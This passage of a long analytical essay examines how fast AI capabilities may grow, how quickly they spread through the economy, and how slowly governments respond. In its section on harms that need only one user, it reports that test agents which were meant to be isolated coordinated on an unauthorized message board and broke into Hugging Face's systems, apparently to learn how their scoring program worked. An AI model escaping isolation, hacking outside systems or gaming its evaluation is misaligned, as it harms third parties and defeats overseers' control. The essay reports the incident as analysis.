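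- Spending has the simplest limit. The cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year and was on course to pass $1 billion in 2027. At that rate, one run would cost about $14 billion in 2030 and $1.1 trillion in 2035.

Spending growth therefore has to slow within about a decade, even if every power station and chip factory is built on time. But nothing on the list forces it to slow by 2028, when the two-year forecasts end.

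Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner because he thinks extra computing power will bring smaller gains. Companies use computing power for initial training, for reinforcement learning, and for inference, which includes letting a finished model reason longer about each answer. Reinforcement learning gives a model little information for the computing power it uses, because the model writes out a long chain of reasoning and learns only at the end whether its answer was right. By Ord's estimate, summarized in *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves a model's performance about as much as tripling inference.

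Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started small. In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, Ord estimated that companies could expand it about tenfold before it used as much computing power as initial training. Suppose initial training uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses 10. The tenfold expansion raises the total from 110 to 200, which companies can manage. Another tenfold expansion raises it from 200 to 1,100. Ord thinks companies have enough computing power for that step too, but by then the gains that required little extra computing power are over. He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with only a little in 2026.

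He also argues that much of the progress on agent benchmarks, including METR's, came from spending far more on each attempt. A chart that leaves out cost could keep rising for a while after progress per dollar has slowed.

Ord's account of the costs is convincing, but the date of the slowdown depends on nobody finding a new way to turn computing power into capability, and he says nobody knows whether someone will. The slowdown is hard to see so far, since Epoch's index rose about as fast in 2026 as in 2025.

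*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, written by someone with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that AI will soon run into limits on computing power, algorithms, data, scientific experiments and the predictability of the world. It expects AI to plateau at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge, because a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth.

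This is too strong, because a scarce input stops growth only if nothing can replace it. The post treats existing human knowledge as the main source of training data, and its author cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out the following year. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. One commenter agreed that the curve would be S-shaped but expected it to level off far above human ability. The human brain is limited by neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second, far slower than computers run, and by having to fit through the birth canal. An S-curve levels off eventually, but its shape gives no reason to expect that to happen near human ability.

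### The forecasters' record

Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast and others too slow. The best-known forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI takes over programming and then research at a leading company during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own group's work and found that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July they raised this figure to about 75%.

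The average hides large errors. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmarks and data centers, while AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Someone from the AI Futures side replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. The critic's figure matters more because the scenario's whole plot depends on AI doing research, but it was also the hardest to measure.

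Broader groups of experts have tended to underestimate progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, about progress on several AI tests. Superforecasters gave the results reached by 2025 an average probability of about 10%, and AI experts gave them about 25%. Respondents to another survey overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, expecting 88% when it was 81%, but underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

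People who follow the field closely make similar mistakes. In 2025 Greenblatt thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would in most cases require a trend-breaking breakthrough. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* corrects its author's estimate of time horizons on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, from about four times METR's to about twenty times.

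The AI Futures Project's own forecasts moved by years within months:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (the group's model) | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| January 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 (all the forecasters) | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

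An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one it would rather keep than its human researchers. The December date comes from the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, which explains that the new model gave more weight to shortages of power, data centers and chips. Four months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

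Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that extrapolating time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers instead. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The speedup is more closely related to that milestone, but the data on it are less reliable.

The November forecast was mainly a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They kept only the simulated futures in which it happened, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations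 gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The update also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, and warned that it had been published quickly and might contain modeling errors.

The forecasters' method has a problem because METR's estimates were very uncertain. Suppose the model was right to give a 1.7-fold effect a 4% chance, and METR was five times as likely to report what it did if the effect was real as if it was not. The chance that the effect was real would then be only about 17%. For that chance to pass 50%, METR's report would have to be more than 24 times as likely if the effect was real. If the forecasters instead conclude that the model was wrong, they have less reason to trust the February date, which comes from the same model. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but several also rely on figures from Anthropic,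 so those are not independent checks.

A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is still possible, and the group deserves credit for publishing numbers that others can check. But its forecast can move by more than a year in three months, so it should come with a wide range of dates.

Many experts expect later dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for automating all remote work is 2045. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Ord's own median for AI that could transform the world is 2038, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years. These milestones are more demanding than an automated coder, so the fast and slow camps disagree partly because they are forecasting different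 things.

### The historians' objection

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think better data would not settle the debate over how much AI will change society. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect profound change, and "skeptics". Each side has to decide whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, over what period predictions make sense, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. They think science can't prove any of the answers, and that people mostly reach them through metaphors and beliefs about history.

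Fisher and Severini give good examples of the risks of extending a trend. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the regular doubling of coal extraction, extended it to human thought, and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. They also question the surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. People who agree to answer a survey about such machines probably already take them seriously, and most of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized. Fisher and Severini criticize skeptics as well, arguing that Modis, who fits S-curves to almost everything, assumes what he is trying to explain.

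In their view, anyone who expects a transformation carries a heavy burden of proof, because all three answers have to support that expectation. They also warn that the belief can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that think powerful AI is inevitable will race to build it first.

This criticism works well against Kurzweil and Vinge, but it matters less for premise 5, which concerns only the next few years. A machine can break into a hospital's network without being intelligent in any deep sense, and a two-year forecast doesn't require a theory of history. Evidence can also partly answer the third question, since Farmer and Lafond measured how often trends continued.

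A government that plans for slow progress is also making a forecast, and that forecast needs evidence too. Doubt about a trend is not evidence for a slower one. Ord compares such a government to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not. An opinion piece in South Africa's Daily Maverick accepts that the November forecasts "may well be wrong" but asks why so many plans assume that we have decades.

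Uncertainty about the doubling time can raise the expected result. If the doubling time is equally likely to be four months or seven, the expected horizon after two years is about 600 hours. If it is certain to be five and a half months, the midpoint, the expected horizon is only 330 hours.

Every exponential trend ends eventually and few speed up for long, so a slowdown is more likely than an acceleration, but that is little help in estimating whether a trend will last the next few years. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott suggested a crude rule for this. If we have no reason to think we are near a trend's beginning or end, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is T/(T + t), where T is how long it has lasted already. METR's trend has lasted about seven years, so by this rule it has a 70% chance of lasting at least three more. The faster trend since 2024 has lasted about three years,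 so its chance is 50%. The rule ignores everything we know about chips, budgets and algorithms, so someone who expects an earlier end can fairly reject these numbers, but should then say which input will run out and when.

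## How quickly new capabilities change the world outside the laboratory

AI capabilities could keep growing for years and still change little outside the laboratory. Before a model affects jobs, prices or public services, someone has to turn it into a product and people have to start using it. Premise 6 is that this happens quickly. The best-known argument against this premise is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

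Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it in a new legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan lists several in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank based on the essay. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell, users need time to learn, and some uses require changes to organizations or laws.

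Some problems also appear only in real use. Prospect gives two examples. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations, and programs for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed when hospitals tried them.

Benchmarks measure AI's capabilities, which are only the first stage of social change, so a trend in benchmark scores overstates how fast society is changing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. According to Narayanan, the reason doesn't seem to be that anyone has found a particular capability at which radiologists beat AI.

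Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Quick changes in how people work could therefore refute their view, but METR's time horizons, which measure capabilities, can't.

### Forty years of electric motors

The economic historian Paul David studied an earlier case, the electrification of American factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarizes David's finding that factory electrification took about forty years to become widespread.

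The main obstacle to gains from electric power was the design of the factory. A steam engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to machines packed closely around them. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* describes how owners first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came from putting a small motor on each machine, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down one that still worked. Productivity growth in manufacturing finally rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s.

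Long delays between a technology's invention and its adoption are common. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the delay in the places that will adopt AI first. They also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. These findings give reason to expect a delay in adopting AI, but a shorter one than the 45-year average.

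### How many firms use AI

AI is in some ways easier to adopt than electric motors were, because it runs on computers that firms already own and people can use it by typing. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites figures showing that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. It also notes that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two.

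Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion depends on how much people use a tool and for what, not just on whether they have access to it. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. This last example partly weakens their argument, because they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose a reasoning model automatically, so a single design change ended a delay that had seemed to come from people's slow-changing habits.

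The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks about their recent use of AI. In November 2025, about 11% of American workers were at firms that used AI to produce goods or services, a percentage point lower than shortly before, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which gives higher numbers. On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. If the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of American firms will use AI in a little under five years. The share grew by about a fifth over the eight months, whereas time horizons grow about 3.6-fold in that time at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

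Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, according to the Japanese article @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training program, which are probably keener on new methods than most. Much of the disagreement disappears once the surveys are sorted by how much use they require:

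| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Businesses from the Goldman Sachs program that use AI | 86% |
| Firms in four countries that use some form of AI | 69% |
| US firms that recently used AI in any business function | 22% |
| Businesses from the Goldman Sachs program that have fully integrated AI into their core operations | 15% |
| Firms in four countries that saw any effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025 | 11% |

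These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Most firms have tried AI, but few have reorganized around it, and the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The pace also varies by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of their release. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs three to five more years for approval, training and integration into hospitals.

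### The slowest step

Even in programming, where fast effects are most likely because programmers adopted AI early and it is very good at their work, a large gain in one step can produce a small gain in total output.

Suppose a software company has to code, review and release each new feature. It can code 10 a week, review 12 and release 15, so it finishes 10.

| Stage | Before AI | AI triples coding | Review capacity also doubles |
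|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Review | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Release | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Features finished each week | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Tripling the speed of coding raises output by only 20%, because reviewers can't keep up. If the company then doubles its review capacity, releases become the slowest step and output stops rising at 15, however fast coding becomes.

Real software development looks similar. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers before and after they began using AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, as MIT Sloan reports. App stores received more new apps, but total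 downloads did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so each is a very poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, in the formula for combining two equally weighted inputs, increasing one input alone 2.8-fold would raise output by only 24%, and even an unlimited amount of it would raise output by only 26%. The actual increase of 30% is close, but this is not an independent check because the elasticity comes from the same data.

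These results describe tools that mainly write code. AI that could also review it, test it and talk to customers would speed up the other stages too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this view to proponents of rapid change, who expect very capable systems to learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. This is plausible for problems that take skill or effort, but much less so where the delay comes from somebody's right to refuse. For example, a regulator could still take a year to approve a hospital's application even if the hospital's AI system wrote it perfectly overnight.

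How much a delay matters also depends on what kind of technology AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it to three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer effects, the dynamo because it led to many further inventions and the microscope because it made research more productive. If AI is like the microscope, a fairly small number of researchers could use it to change the world before most firms had adopted it.

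### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the strongest version of that case. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of Forethought, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows slowly, by 4% a year at most.
2. AI's total cognitive labor, the thinking that all running AI systems do together, grows about 25-fold a year. Efficiency gains let developers run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model on the same chips, and the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold.
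3. Once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers, total research effort therefore explodes. If each side contributes 1 unit at that point, the total is 2. A year later it is 26.
4. More research effort produces faster technological progress.

The claim that AI's cognitive labor is growing about 600 times as fast as human research effort comes from dividing a growth rate of 2,400% for AI by one of 4% for humans. This ratio doesn't measure how much research AI does now.

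The second step has good evidence, at least for cost. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (pieces of text, a little shorter than a word) from one of its best models. Less than three years later, a model with a better score on a standard knowledge test cost about $0.04, a 500-fold reduction. But cheaper copies, however many there are, add to research effort only if they can do research tasks such as designing a useful experiment. When AI will match human researchers depends on its capability and reliability, and the number of copies is a poor measure of either.

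MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that growth continues at 25-fold. They expect power supplies and other limits to slow it within a decade, and in the more moderate of their two scenarios AI research effort grows at least 12-fold a year on average. (In the faster one, AI also speeds up its own improvement.)

Even the moderate scenario is enough if research consists only of thinking. A century of human research growing at 4% a year amounts to about 1,250 times the work researchers now do in a year. If AI starts by doing as much research as humans do and then grows 12-fold a year, it does that much work in a little over three years. Ideas get harder to find, but that doesn't change this result because they get equally hard for humans and AI. Duplicated effort changes it slightly. If λ, the exponent for duplication in Jones's equation, is 0.6 for both, AI takes a little over four years.

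### Experiments and factories

The fourth step is the weakest, because much research also needs physical experiments, which AI can't carry out by reasoning alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. How much slower depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

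Suppose the capacity to run experiments keeps growing at 4% a year, while AI research effort grows 12-fold. Using the same formula for two inputs with equal weights, a century of progress takes this long:

| How well thinking replaces experiments | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Research needs no experiments | About 3 years |
| Elasticity of 1 | About 6 years |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | More than 80 years |

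A modest change in one poorly known number changes the forecast from an explosion to a slight speed-up. Mathematics and much of computer science are probably near the top of the table. Medicine may be near the bottom, since a trial that follows patients for five years can't be finished sooner.

The last row may be too pessimistic because AI could also help build laboratories. If robots and better designs let experimental capacity double every year, the 80 years would shrink to about nine, even with an elasticity of 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect explosive industrial growth to follow rapid technological progress. But existing factories would have to build the first robots, using existing mines, power stations and building permits, and world output currently takes more than twenty years to double. A century of progress in a decade would therefore require thinking to replace most experiments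 or physical industry to grow faster than it ever has. Either could happen, but the growth in AI's cognitive labor is not evidence that either will.

Narayanan and Kapoor think improvements in AI's own design can't remove such limits, because the limits lie outside the AI system. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

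Both sides agree that human institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this delays the use of AI and gives people time to shape it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue instead that it delays the response, and write that speeding up technology tenfold would be like keeping its usual pace while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Each side is right about some uses of AI. Slow institutions hold back a new drug, because it can't reach patients until a regulator approves it and doctors prescribe it. But a criminal with a new way to break into computers needs no one's permission, so slow institutions delay only the defense.

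### Harms that need only one user

Broad economic benefits require millions of people to change how they work, but some harms require only one capable AI system, or one person who knows how to use it. The adoption surveys are therefore nearly irrelevant to those harms.

The clearest example so far is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

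Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risks of AI arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample, because the agents were still in a developer's test. Running agents with a path to the internet could be considered a kind of deployment, but then deployment can begin before any customer has seen the product, and the long delay between capability and effect that is supposed to give society time becomes very short.

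Their emphasis on resilience looks better. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its agents were probably responsible.

Human attackers use AI too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work. The sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks that Burnham reported a year later requires some adoption, since many criminals have to learn the new methods. But criminals have fewer rules to follow than a hospital does, and a method that fails nine times out of ten can still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing.

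Defense depends much more than attack on how quickly new technology spreads. A software company can use AI to find a security flaw and publish a repair the same day, but the repair protects only the organizations that install it, and attackers can look for those that haven't. If hospitals and town councils take months to update their computers, faster AI progress can increase the danger even when attackers and defenders have equally good models.

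### A trial in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the most feared example of a harm that a few people could cause. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving, which suggested that AI might soon let beginners do dangerous work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants then attempted laboratory tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

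AI gave no significant advantage on the main measure, despite its excellent scores on written tests. This is good evidence for the gap between invention and use that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It also shows that a harm can be hard to cause even when it doesn't require wide adoption. The user still has to handle cells and equipment correctly, which is difficult to learn from text.

However, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times as likely, a moderate disadvantage, to 2.6 times. Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, far too few for a precise estimate.

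The models were also much weaker than the best ones of spring 2026, whose time horizons were several times longer. A longer time horizon on computer tasks doesn't improve a beginner's manual skills, but it may mean better advice when an experiment fails. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Hong and colleagues also tested only novices. AI might help trained biologists more, because they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

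## How long governments take to respond

Premise 7 begins with the claim that institutions respond slowly. The governance lag is the time between the appearance of a capability and an enforceable rule that addresses it. It has five parts, which can overlap:

- Noticing: officials learn that the capability exists and decide that it matters.
- Agreeing: the people with power over the decision settle on what to do.
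- Legislating: they turn the agreement into a binding text and pass it.
- Building capacity: regulators hire staff and write technical standards, and companies prepare.
- Enforcing: a regulator gains the power to punish violations and uses it.

Complaints about slow government are usually about the third part, which is sometimes the shortest.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about this problem. In his chapter, Marchant, a law professor, gives two causes.

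Legislators often write laws as if conditions will stay the same. In 1990 the US Congress imposed stricter duties on states the further they exceeded the ozone limit of the time. Yet the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. After the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale of duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

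The second cause is that the institutions themselves have slowed down. Legislatures can handle only a few issues each session and often wait for a disaster before acting. Agencies must complete more and more analysis before issuing a rule. Courts can take years to decide a single case. In 2001, an American appeals court was still judging Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier.

Governments can also adopt a rule quickly and then keep it too long. When a technology keeps changing, how long they take to correct a rule matters as much as how long they take to write it. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at a time when scientists thought few substances did. Later tests suggested that about half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts refused to let agencies exempt trivial risks, and Congress didn't change the law until 1996.

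Marchant describes his examples as anecdotal and acknowledges that scholars disagree about how much rulemaking has slowed. His evidence that technology is accelerating is even weaker because it relies partly on Kurzweil and on counts of patents and journals. But his examples do support premise 7, which requires institutions to take years to respond, though not to be getting slower.

### Collingridge's dilemma

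David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard for governments to act early. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that it is very hard to control (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Los Angeles, for example, had already grown up around the car when a chemist worked out in the 1950s that exhaust fumes were causing its smog.

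Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite his dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. For example, a hospital can drop a faulty AI model within days if it can switch suppliers, but not if it has rebuilt its records around a single one.

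*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with decades of later experience and finds it real but often manageable. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of it. Yet the worst civilian accident, at Chernobyl, has a projected death toll of about 4,000, while pollution from American coal power killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. The article counts reactor safety as a success but excludes nuclear waste and weapons from that judgment. Regulators couldn't predict every way a reactor might fail, but they could compensate because they had only a small number of plants to watch, run by competent organizations, and could insist on several layers of protection in each.

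The article puts AI among the hard cases because the word covers so many different things that a rule for "AI" is likely to miss some dangers and burden harmless uses. That is fair for AI as a whole, but frontier models look more like nuclear plants. Only a handful of companies have trained one, and three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations. This concentration makes frontier models easier to regulate, but the advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because nobody can recall the copies.

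### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and set duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier. These are the five parts of the lag for such models, counted from that release:

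| Part | What ended it | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | EU governments add general-purpose AI to their draft, December 2022 | 30 |
| Agreeing | Negotiators reach a political deal, December 2023 | 12 |
| Legislating | The Act enters into force, August 2024 | 8 |
| Building capacity | Duties for general-purpose models begin, August 2025 | 12 |
| Enforcing | The Commission gains the power to fine their developers, August 2026 | 12 |
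| Total | | 74 |

Noticing the problem was the longest stage of the EU's response. Turning the deal into law immediately would have cut the total response time by only about a tenth. Lawmakers chose the last two years of delay so that companies and the new European AI Office could prepare.

The total also depends on what counts as the capability appearing. GPT-3 could write passable text, but few people outside the field saw it as something to regulate. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 44 months.

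The high-risk duties, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, have taken longer. The first were due to apply in August 2026 and the rest in August 2027, but the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

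That amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, less than a year after users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualized pictures of real people. The EU can evidently act within months when a deadline is close and a suitable bill is already under discussion.

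The UN panel puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at four to seven months. This is how many doublings fit into the Act's history at each end of that range:

| From the proposal in April 2021 to | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 | 6 | 10 |
| Enforcement for general-purpose models, August 2026 | 63 | 9 | 16 |
| First high-risk duties, December 2027 | 79 | 11 | 20 |
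| Remaining high-risk duties, August 2028 | 87 | 12 | 22 |

Nine doublings multiply a quantity by about 500, and sixteen multiply it by about 65,000. Both figures assume a constant pace, but progress was slower before 2024 than afterward. Assuming a doubling time of seven months until the start of 2024 and four months from then on gives about twelve doublings by August 2026, or roughly 5,000-fold growth.

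A better reason to treat all these numbers as illustrations is that most of the Act concerns harms that don't grow with the length of programming tasks AI can complete. Software that rejects job applicants because of their sex does the same damage whether the best models can complete minute-long or day-long programming tasks. Another is that lawmakers rewrote the text as AI changed. They settled the main rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, so those rules were 32 months old when enforcement began, long enough for between four and a half and eight doublings.

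One of those rules could still become outdated quickly. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. As algorithms become more efficient, developers can train equally capable models with less computation and stay below that threshold. The drafters avoided the mistake Congress made with ozone by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new Act.

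### Faster laws in American states

California's legislature took up a bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

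Each state took less than two years to get from the first bill to the start date, about a third of the time the EU took from proposal to enforcement. But the state laws do much less, mainly requiring a few large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That takes far less preparation than setting standards for AI in hiring, banking and medical devices. New York could also reach agreement faster by copying another state. Even so, the 22 months from New York's first bill to its start date are long enough for three to five and a half doublings.

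### What made some responses quick

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a fast response to a new danger. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the treaty 28 months later, and it took effect in January 1989. But the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had identified the danger from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in spray cans and refrigerators, in 1974. Measured from then, the lag was more than fourteen years. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts CFCs among the hard cases because the way they did harm was new to science.

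Governments reached an agreement quickly once the ozone hole was discovered. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986 while it was developing substitutes. The first version of the treaty only halved production of the main CFCs, but it let governments tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. Within a decade, rich countries had almost stopped making those chemicals.

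Governments acted much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, and ministers imposed England's first lockdown under a 1984 public health law. Britain authorized a vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The deaths were impossible to ignore, most of the legal powers already existed, and laboratories had worked on similar vaccines for years.

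The response was still too slow, because infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days. The UK's official inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Even a week's delay, which is very short for a government, is long enough for infections to increase fivefold if they double every three days.

AI companies and the US government also moved fast in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. Seventeen days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. They signed it eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

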